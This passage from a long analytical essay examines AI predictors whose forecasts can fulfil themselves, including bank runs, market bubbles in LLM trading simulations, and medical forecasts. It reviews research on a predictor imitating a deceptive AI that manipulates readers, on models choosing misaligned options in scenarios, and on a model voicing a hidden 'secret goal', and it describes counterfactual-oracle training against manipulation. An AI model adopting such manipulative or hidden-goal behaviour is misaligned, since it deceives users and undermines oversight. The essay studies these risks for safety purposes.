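P(θ | a) is proportional to P(θ) · P(a | θ), but P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

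The same thing can happen in the market report. Suppose the figures are weak in half of all months. Each sentence an analyst writes has a 90 per cent chance of being gloomy if the figures are weak and a 10 per cent chance if they are strong. The predictor hasn't seen this month's figures, and a random draw gives it a gloomy opening.

If it treats that opening as evidence, the probability of weak figures rises to

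(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The predictor's next sentence will then be gloomy with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If that sentence is gloomy, the predictor becomes 99 per cent sure that the figures are weak, though it has learned nothing about them. If the predictor instead treats the opening as its own act, its probability that the figures are weak correctly stays at 0.5.

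Good outside information makes the mistake much less serious. Suppose a user supplies a sales figure that is 99 times as likely in a strong month as in a weak one. The predictor that took its gloomy opening as evidence lowers its probability of weak figures from 90 to about 8 per cent, while the predictor that did not lowers it from 50 to 1 per cent. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many domains the observations are informative enough to make the effect negligible. They expect it to cause problems where observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more.

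They also ran a small demonstration with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model imitated an expert who knew the best arm and pulled it 60 per cent of the time. When the model treated its past pulls as evidence of what the expert knew, it tended to repeat itself. In one run of 20 rounds, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won five times. When it treated its pulls as its own actions, it tried more arms, and in all three runs it chose the best one at least four times in the last five rounds. With only three runs of each kind, the demonstration just illustrates the point, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

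This remedy requires the model to tell which words are its own, since only then can it treat them as acts. That need not make the collapse more likely, because in the scheme of Ortega and colleagues the model still predicts the expert. After its own gloomy opening, it predicts what an analyst who knew the figures would write next, and that question still has a right answer. The collapse happens when the model instead predicts what it will write next itself.

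*Conditioning Predictive Models* hopes for a model that avoids that change by ignoring authorship. The model would predict what would follow if the text so far existed on the internet, whoever produced it. This keeps the prediction tied to the outside world, but the model would also treat its own words as evidence, which is the mistake in the prize game. A predictor that generalised in this way would avoid the collapse, but its own words could still lead it to believe in weak figures.

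Avoiding both problems requires a training method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model's loss depends on how well it predicted that. A stop-gradient keeps the model's own action from contributing to the update. This method needs someone present to supply the expert's answer. Old records don't contain it, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning this from records alone as an open problem. They also warned that developers who add a model's output to its training text will only confirm its delusions.

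### What a model expects an AI to write

A predictor can rely on what it has learned about AI systems if it concludes that some AI wrote the text, even if it never identifies itself as the author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote a short essay on the future of AI. When the phrase "This article was written by" followed the essay, the model completed it with "an AI writer", but when the phrase came straight after the title, the model completed it with "Sophia". The researchers took this as a sign that the model might have recognised the essay as machine-made.

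This is weak evidence, as the researchers' own notes show. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. Such a phrase at the end of any article might suggest an AI author, regardless of what the article was like. The researchers also got different outputs when they tried again later. Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so even the other answer may not have referred to a human.

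In their chess comparison, a predictor has to explain an exceptionally strong game. In 1990 the most likely explanation was two exceptional human players. By 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer, even if the moves were identical. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of other kinds of work, so asking a predictor for an unusually good text makes it more likely to predict an AI author. The growing amount of AI text online also raises the starting probability that any text has an AI author.

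The risk described in the paper is that the predictor may imitate a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, though an AI author may also be harmless. For example, somebody might ask the predictor for a complete solution to AI alignment, published a year from now. The predictor might think there is 1 chance in 10,000 that people will publish one by then, and 1 chance in 1,000 that a deceptive AI will publish something that looks like one in order to manipulate its readers. If such a document exists, the deceptive AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it, so the predictor's best guess at the text is a manipulative one.

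This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. The paper compares it to a human researcher who is trying to act as a malign superintelligence would, and nobody should trust that person's advice. The problem can also arise when the training data contains no text by such an AI, because the predictor only needs to treat one as possible.

Feeding answers back into the predictor makes this worse. A year's worth of research is even less likely to be human work if it appears overnight than if it appears after a year, so a chain of requests gradually makes an AI author the best explanation. The predictor might conclude, correctly, that the research came from a predictor like itself. According to the paper, this isn't reassuring, because the predictor may not think that the most likely such system is safe.

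Developers could try removing AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict an AI author. This would probably not be enough, according to the paper. A few missed documents would teach the model that AI-written text can appear in its data, and a manipulative AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. The paper's most modest suggestion is to ask only for work that a human could plausibly have produced.

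All of this assumes that the model treats a request as an observation to explain. But a modern assistant normally tries to write a proof when a user asks for one. It has learned to play a particular character, and its behavior depends on how it represents that character.

### A character made mostly of predictions

In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that this character was barely defined at first. Developers asked language models to continue conversations between a person and a helpful AI assistant at a time when no such assistant existed. The training text included examples of how physicists and detectives talk, but no real examples of this character. The developers described it in a few broad words, chiefly that it was helpful, honest and harmless, and the models had to fill in the rest. Later models were trained on conversations with early assistants and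 articles about them, and used this text to fill in more of the character.

A commenter on *the void* compared this to writing dialogue for an alien species called xyzzys. You might know their home planet and some of the things they say, but you would have to make up what a xyzzy says when teased, or why it wants to talk to humans, and then build on what you made up.

Telling the model that its character is a language model makes the gap harder to fill, because a language model would say whatever it predicts a language model would say. In a comment, nostalgebraist calls this "under-determination via self-reference". As with the market report, any answer is then correct. If neither the description nor the training examples settle whether the assistant claims to enjoy its work, the model may answer from stories and speculation about AI because no other material is available.

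Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agreed with most of the essay but thought it underestimated post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He imagined a model with two possible characters, one good and one bad. Discussion of misaligned AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, he wrote, but post-training shifts it far more. Two bits would multiply the odds of the bad character by four, which hardly matters if post-training then divides those odds by a million.

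Another commenter replied that many different characters would behave well throughout post-training, including some that only pretend to be good. If two characters give the same answers to every training question, post-training leaves the odds between them unchanged instead of dividing them by a million, so the factor of four remains. This is the equal-loss argument about self-consistent answers, applied to characters. It doesn't show that the factor would remain in practice, because gradient descent doesn't update probabilities as neatly as this calculation does. But it does mean that the outcome depends on whether post-training ever puts the two characters in situations where they would act differently, and not just on how much post-training there is.

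### Experiments with text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI has such an effect. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving well.

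The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. About two thirds of the scenarios came from articles and podcasts, and these were also the subjects of the artificial documents. The rest came from textbooks, and no artificial documents covered them. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

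| Text about AI in the training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios they didn't cover. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the others. Each question has two options, so the 51 per cent could come from a model with no consistent preference. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models more likely to choose the misaligned option.

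The 9 per cent figure also needs some care. For each article scenario, the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and makes the right one, often giving its reasons, which is close to teaching the answers. The textbook scenarios are a fairer test, though they cover the same broad kinds of danger, and the rate fell just as sharply on them.

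Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which bears on Hubinger's objection. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time in the article scenarios, against 9 per cent for the model with extra good examples. So post-training didn't remove the difference, but it was light by the standards of the leading developers. It included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI. The training therefore included few choices on which the characters would have acted differently, which is the situation the commenter described.

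However, after post-training, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a developer can't predict a text's effect from its moral tone alone. Adding good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining reduced the misaligned rate after post-training to 15.2 per cent, close to the 13.2 per cent achieved by adding them throughout.

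The models were small, and the researchers trained each kind only once. Choosing between two written options is also very different from using real tools over several days. But the design suits the present question because it measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and a collapsed predictor would have to rely on that prediction. The experiment therefore supports the last step of the collapse, in which writing about AI determines what the model writes as an AI. It doesn't test the earlier steps, because the researchers told the models that they were AI assistants instead of leaving them to infer it.

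In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) collect other evidence for that last step. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one test, someone started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example of an AI's goal in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it. The model seems to have filled in the most familiar secret goal for an AI.

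The example shows where the content came from, but the prompt already included the premise that there was a secret. They also describe a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

A predictor's expectation of how AI systems write may also draw on what it has learned about people. Marks and colleagues note that assistants sometimes talk about "our ancestors" and "our biology", and that a Claude model running a vending machine business once told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. They also cite research on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model is acting as an assistant. The same direction exists before post-training,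 where it appears to represent helpful human professionals. A predictor that takes itself for an AI may therefore write much as a human consultant would, and its expectation of how AI systems write could be closer to the analyst's 70 per cent than to the 30 per cent in the opening example.

### Would developers fix this anyway?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a model that only predicted its own next words would be of little use. For example, its market reports would not reflect what was happening in the market. Customers would complain, and developers would have to fix the problem to sell the product, whether or not they cared about safety. This is a good reply to the fear of complete collapse, and the usefulness of current assistants supports it.

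But customers only press developers to fix faults they can notice. Suppose one model predicts what an excellent analyst would write, and another predicts what an excellent AI would write. Both produce reports that fit the figures, so both sell. They may differ only in answers the customer can't check, such as advice about the distant future or a plan too complicated to follow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore treats predicting AI systems in general as a separate and more serious problem, which developers have no commercial reason to solve. It makes the same point about a predictor that starts to model the effects of its own forecasts.

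The bank run combines the two, because a newspaper checking its predictor's forecasts would find either 0.1 or 0.9 accurate. A predictor that expects AI systems to sound measured might start from a low number and end at 0.1, while one trained on stories of machines announcing disaster might start high and end at 0.9. No experiment has shown this happening. It would require only that the first guess depend on what the predictor expects an AI to say, and the results of Tice and colleagues make that plausible.

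Assistant training changes the problem by giving the author definite habits. Suppose developers reward reports that follow the figures and penalise those that don't. When somebody asks the trained assistant to predict next month's report, it can reason that the report will follow the figures, which will probably be weak, so the report will probably be gloomy. If the assistant keeps to that habit regardless of its forecast, the response function is flat, and the correct forecast again depends on the economy. The habit has the same effect as the editor in the earlier example, but on every report instead of one in a hundred.

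How much this solves depends on how completely training specifies the character. nostalgebraist wants developers to write a much fuller character, with virtues described as vividly as stories about AI describe its dangers, and to stop telling it that it is a next-word predictor. One reader pointed out that the character a model absorbs may differ from the one its developers describe. In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote that assistant characters seemed to be getting less coherent, but acknowledged that this impression was subjective. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, or whether the underlying model might have aims of its own.

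Even a complete and stable character settles only the questions its traits bear on. For example, a trained commitment to honesty rules out printing 1 for the bank but doesn't determine whether to print 0.1 or 0.9.

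## What do experiments and forecasters in use show?

No published experiment appears to have given a trained predictor a question with several self-consistent answers, such as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the bank, and recorded which one it picks. The 2023 simulations calculated what an ideal score-maximiser would report and did not test a trained model. Researchers have tested parts of the problem by asking language models to predict their own outputs, having copies of a model try to match each other's arbitrary choices, and putting models in simulated markets where the forecasts set the price. Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is argument that forecasts could change outcomes, and few people have measured how much they do.

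### Can a language model predict what it will say?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and asked them to predict a property of the completion they would write, such as its second character. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. The researchers then gave them the same prompt in a separate conversation and compared the completion with the prediction. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent after it was fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

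A model could learn that much from the examples, without special knowledge of itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model has privileged access to its own state only if it does better than another model with the same information. Binder and colleagues had run a test of this kind. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent and Llama 36.6 per cent.

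They suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then identifying the property. That would explain why the trained models couldn't beat the simple guess when predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A market report is much more like a story than a single word, so these results give little reason to think that a model can simulate its own report in one pass.

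Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that a model predicts similar models better and is most similar to itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models each learned to predict their own behaviour and the other's, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict it more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Both results could be right, because explaining behaviour is a different task from forecasting it.

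The broadest test so far had mostly negative results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, which covered behaviours such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model how often it would behave that way in each situation. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track it at all.

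| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
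| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model that answers a question about itself therefore seems to draw mainly on a theory of how AI assistants behave. This is the best evidence so far that a predictor falls back on what an AI would say. The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The largest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

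Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so each tuned model's predictions partly described the model as it was before tuning. This is a measured case of the self-reference regress, although the influence came through training, not through anyone reading a forecast.

These results complicate the market report. The rule f(p) = p is exact when a model predicts the next piece of its own text, but it may not be when an assistant says in words how its next report will end. The assistant may base that forecast on its general beliefs about AI systems, then write the report from this month's figures. In the experiments by Binder and colleagues and by Blandfort and Pawar, the response function was flat, so there was only one right answer, and the models still often missed it.

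### Can copies of a model settle on the same arbitrary answer?

Suppose one copy of the predictor forecasts the market report and another copy writes it without seeing the forecast. The forecast comes true if both copies make the same choice, and no choice is better than any other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran a game with this structure on 16 language models and 301 people. Players had to name, for example, a city, a month or a positive number. Some players only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or differ from it. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

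| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same language model gave the same answer more than half the time without being asked to. A model's arbitrary choice is therefore far from random, which supports the worry that a thousand newspapers using the same model would all print the same forecast. In the most extreme case, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time even when asked to differ.

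The models also changed their choices when they had to match a partner, so they weren't just repeating a habit. When asked for any positive number, they gave 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent when they had to match. Their written reasoning covered which answer would stand out to the other player. A predictor could break a tie between self-consistent forecasts in the same way, by choosing the one a predictor would be expected to give.

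Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy, or that it was "another person", changed their reasoning a great deal but had little effect on how often they agreed. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduced agreement in all three tasks.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied what makes an answer stand out. They gave models lists of options that researchers had earlier used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and shuffled the order. More reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose whichever option came first in the shuffled list. If a predictor did this in the bank example, its forecast would depend on whether the prompt mentioned 0.1 or 0.9 first.

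On the Nottingham questions, the models also tended to choose central options. If they did the same when forecasting, they would tend to choose 0.6, which has the worst expected score of the three. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised agreement to or above the human level, so a sentence in the prompt can change how a model breaks ties.

In these games, though, a player names a city rather than making a forecast, and has no response function to work out. The skill may also have little to do with self-knowledge, since the models that Binder and colleagues had trained to predict their own behavior did not clearly improve at coordinating with their own copies.

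### Simulated markets where forecasts set the price

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, did use known response functions. In each market, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. If m is the average forecast, the price was (20/21)(m + 3) in one kind of market and (20/21)(123 − m) in the other, plus a little noise. Both have a single self-consistent price, 60, but a higher forecast raises the price in the first and lowers it in the second.

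When the models could see their reasoning from at least three earlier periods and had a high temperature setting, prices reached 60 quickly in the second kind of market and slowly in the first, as they do with human players. Forecasts influence prices equally strongly in both markets, with a slope of 0.95 in the first and −0.95 in the second. The direction of the influence matters because forecasters rarely move their forecasts all the way to the latest price. If a forecaster moves halfway, its new forecast is about 98 per cent as far from 60 as its old one in the first market, but only about 2 per cent as far in the second.

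*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of a choice between self-consistent answers, using a market built for 15 language models. Each period's price equalled the average forecast of the next period's price plus 3, all divided by 1.05. A constant price of 60 satisfies this rule, and so does any path that starts above 60 and whose excess over 60 grows by 5 per cent each period. For example, if everyone expects the price to be 70 today, 70.50 next period and about 175 fifty periods from now, it will follow that path. There are infinitely many such paths, and the price rule does not determine which one occurs.

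Three models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, stayed at or very near 60. Five others produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three periods, and the remaining seven did neither. Most of the bubbles grew faster than 5 per cent a period, so those models weren't following a self-consistent path. All six runs of OpenAI's o3 produced bubbles, but only one provably grew too fast. o3 may therefore be an exception, though this doesn't establish that its forecasts were self-consistent.

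When all six traders were copies of one model, the result hardly varied from run to run, except with Qwen3-32B, which produced bubbles in 6 of its 15 runs. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. About half the runs produced a bubble, although only two of the six models had produced bubbles in single-model markets. So chance can determine whether a bubble forms, at least when different models react to each other.

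Forecasting well could also make the market less stable. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of a bubble-prone model, it stopped forecasting 60 and began predicting the others' forecasts. It earned more than they did, and its presence made the bubbles shorter and sharper.

These results show how a group arrives at a price path, but there is still no experiment on how one predictor chooses between answers it knows to be self-consistent. No single model here could make its own forecast come true. Each forecast had one sixth of the weight, and a forecast of tomorrow's price moved today's price, while tomorrow's price depended on the next round of forecasts. The models also didn't know the price rule or how many others were trading.

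Two other studies concern bank runs. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) applies a standard economic model to the balance sheet of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. The model has two self-consistent outcomes, a run and no run, and doesn't predict which will happen. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had fifteen copies of a language model act as depositors in a simulated bank that would survive if they left their money in it. Across seven language models, the bank failed in 77 per cent of simulations.

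Each depositor in that simulation reported its probability of withdrawing, and software then used that probability to choose randomly whether it withdrew. Any report would therefore have been accurate, as with the market report. But the depositors were trying to protect their money, and the two outcomes paid different amounts, so the result can't show what a predictor that cared only about accuracy would do.

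### Do medical forecasts change what happens to patients?

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, but their tumours are the ones that respond to it.

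A hypothetical example shows how the harm can go unnoticed. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50 per cent of them survive six months with treatment but only 30 per cent without it. The other patients survive 70 per cent of the time either way. The centre used to treat everyone but now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60 per cent, which excludes those with fast-growing tumours. Hospitals often judge such models by discrimination, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment widens the survival gap between the groups, even though more patients die.

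Comparing the forecasts with actual survival rates would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 50 per cent survival for a group in which only 30 per cent now survive. But if the centre retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 30 per cent and be right. For a simple setting with two groups of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after it starts guiding treatment, it has changed no outcomes and is therefore useless for decisions. The retrained model fits that description, because it only preserves the harm that the first model did.

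If the centre lowered its threshold to 40 per cent, there would be two self-consistent forecasts for patients with fast-growing tumours, as there were for the bank. A forecast of 50 per cent would lead to treatment and come true, and a forecast of 30 per cent would lead to no treatment and also come true. The retrained model would keep giving the 30 per cent forecast, and one in five of these patients would die who would have survived with treatment.

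These results prove what can happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical simulations, in which harmful models with improved discrimination appeared without extreme assumptions about the treatment. They did not measure the effect in a real hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two similar cases. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a high predicted risk of readmission may prompt follow-up care that prevents it. Both mechanisms are plausible, but their size is hard to measure because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient without the forecast. A hospital could estimate it by showing the forecast to the doctors of some randomly chosen patients and hiding it from the others.

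### Have AI forecasts moved markets?

AI forecasters were trading for real money by 2026. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting the founder of one company, who said its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. In September, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the investing app Public would let customers' AI agents trade on such events or use the market's odds as a signal for other investments.

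So AI forecasts could move prices, and those prices could affect other AI systems' decisions. But a trader's profits show only that its forecasts were better than the market's. If a system buys a contract for 40 cents and collects a dollar when a bill passes, its purchase didn't necessarily help the bill pass. Neither report measures how far the trades moved a price or whether a price changed an event.

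*Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that market odds can fulfil themselves when the people who watch them also determine the outcome, with expectations about interest rates as the clearest case. It acknowledges that separating the effect of the odds from that of other news would require either an event that shifts only the odds or statistical methods that researchers don't yet have. The nearest thing to field evidence is a study that Ballestero and colleagues cite, which found signs that access to generative AI made behaviour in cryptocurrency markets more uniform. That uniformity could make a shared forecast more powerful, but the study doesn't show that any forecast made itself true.

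Older examples have the same gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Moore's Law began as an observation about the progress of computer chips and became a schedule that the whole industry planned around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". His testimony about the mechanism is credible, but nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without the forecast.

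Even the direction of the effect can be unclear. Suppose an investor with a famous record announces that a company's shares are cheap and will do well. Followers buy and the price jumps, so the forecast seems to come true within a day. But anyone who buys at the new price will probably earn less over the next ten years, so the announcement can also make the forecast wrong in the long run. The same problem would arise with a trusted AI forecaster, and its record would no longer show how good its forecasts would have been if nobody had heard them.

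Ordinary forecasting data isn't enough to answer these questions. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) points out that measuring how forecasts affect outcomes requires records that link each forecast to the action it triggered and the outcome that followed. Most datasets contain only the series of outcomes.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of how a predictor breaks ties would be much easier, because software can simulate the depositors. It would take the model's forecast p, calculate f(p) and draw a bank run with that probability. Researchers would give the model the response function f, either as a formula or as a table of past forecasts and results. They would also tell it how its forecast will be scored and the chance of a run if nobody sees a forecast, say 0.5. New functions would be better than the bank example itself, which a model may have read about in training.

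Researchers would run the same model several hundred times on each version, with different random seeds. With 400 answers, they could estimate the share near 0.1 to within about five percentage points. They would need to look at the whole spread of answers, because a model that outputs 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half has the same average as one that always outputs 0.5.

In some trials the prompt would tell the model that the newspaper will print its forecast, and in others that the forecast will stay sealed until the month is over. A third group of prompts would leave this out, which would show what the model assumes by default. For a sealed forecast the right answer is 0.5. For a published one, the number gives a clue to the procedure behind it:

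| Published forecast | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | The model ignores its influence |
| 0.45 to 0.48 | It simulates one or two rounds of reactions |
| 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | It finds a self-consistent answer |
| About 0.97, or 1 | It seeks the best expected score, even at the cost of accuracy |

*Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) shows why this needs a control. Three leading models forecast past market booms and crashes, using prompts that explained in increasing detail how forecasts and prices reinforce each other. The prompts changed the models' accuracy in different ways, although their forecasts could not affect prices from 1999 or 2008. The researchers should therefore also ask about something a forecast cannot affect, such as the weather. If the word "published" changes that forecast too, the model is reacting to the prompt and not to its own influence.

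Suppose the model usually answers 0.1. It might have started from 0.5 and revised its way down, or it might prefer calm depositors, or small numbers. Small changes to the question would separate these explanations:

- Raise the chance of a run without a forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. A model that starts there and keeps revising will switch to 0.9, while one that prefers calm will stay at 0.1.
- Ask for the probability that the bank survives. The self-consistent answers become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and a model that prefers calm will now say 0.9, while one that likes small numbers will still say 0.1.
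- Use one bank with answers at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.85 and another with answers at 0.15, 0.6 and 0.9. A model that picks the accurate answer with the best expected score will choose the lowest for the first bank and the highest for the second.

The order of the table's rows should also vary, as should whether the prompt describes the forecaster as an analyst or an AI. The coordination results suggest that copies of one model will mostly agree with each other and that these details will matter, but this is a guess based on games about cities and numbers.

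The market report needs a different version of the experiment, because nobody knows the response function of a language model that reads its own forecast. Researchers could measure it by putting forecasts of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent into the writer's input and counting how many of the resulting reports are gloomy. If the share of gloomy reports rises in step with the forecasts, the response is close to the diagonal. If it barely changes, the report depends on something else, such as the month's figures, and the forecast has a right answer.

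Prompting a finished model can't show whether training left its choice of forecast open, but researchers could test this by fine-tuning twenty copies of a small model on past banks, changing only the random seed. They would then ask each copy about a bank whose depositors will read the answer. If the copies have the same loss on past banks but some answer 0.1 and others 0.9, chance differences in training determined the answers. If they all agree, the cause is probably the pretraining they share, which researchers could check by repeating the test with models from different developers.

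## Can the question be put so that the answer no longer depends on the forecast?

If training leaves the choice between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 open, developers could ask a question that has only one answer. For example, the newspaper could ask how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast. For the bank, the answer to this counterfactual question is 0.5. But it is difficult to get a model to answer this question. Training on old bank records doesn't guarantee that it will, because the model may answer differently when it expects people to read its forecast.

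### Scoring only the hidden forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a training method that they call the counterfactual oracle. For the newspaper, it would work like this:

1. The predictor gives its forecast, and a random draw then decides whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually the newspaper prints the forecast. The predictor gets a score of zero, whatever happens to the bank.
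3. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, software hides the forecast from everyone, waits to see whether the bank suffers a run, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Let E be the event that the software hides the forecast. The predictor's expected score is

P(E) × (expected score given E).

The first factor is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Given E, nobody reads the forecast, so the response function is flat and a proper rule rewards the true probability, 0.5. On the scale that Oesterheld and colleagues used, 1 − 2(p − y)², the candidates compare as follows:

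| Forecast | Expected score if hidden | True chance of a run if printed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.946 |

Even a predictor that only maximises its score now does best by answering 0.5, though it would answer 1 if published forecasts were scored. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a diagram of two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The score depends only on the second world, which the answer can't affect, so the predictor can't raise its score by making a self-fulfilling prophecy.

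The draw that decides whether a forecast is hidden has to come after the model makes the forecast. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stresses that any question may then turn out to be a training question. A model that would print 1 when readers will see its forecast and 0.5 when they won't has no way to tell which case it is in. If it prints 1, it does badly on the hidden questions, and training on them corrects it. Training on old bank records couldn't do this.

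Training can correct only behaviour that occurs on the hidden questions. If a model gives a manipulative answer to one question in 10,000, and the software hides one in 100, developers should expect to wait about a million questions before scoring such an answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that when the kind of question changes, a model may perform badly until it has been trained on enough questions of the new kind.

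Hiding more forecasts would speed up learning, but the newspaper would lose more of the forecasts it wanted. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the method with a coin toss deciding whether to hide each forecast, so the newspaper would lose half of them. If it hid only one in a hundred, it would lose few but would need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored forecasts.

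In an earlier form of the idea, users rarely lost an answer. The predictor's message passed through a scrubber, a program with a tiny chance of erasing it, and the predictor looked for the message that would be most accurate if the scrubber did erase it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) has the erasure happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. But somebody then has to build the assumption of erasure into the system, which is hard with a trained network. Rubi and Johannes doubt that developers could reliably remove a model's knowledge that people will see its predictions.

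### An accurate answer about a different world

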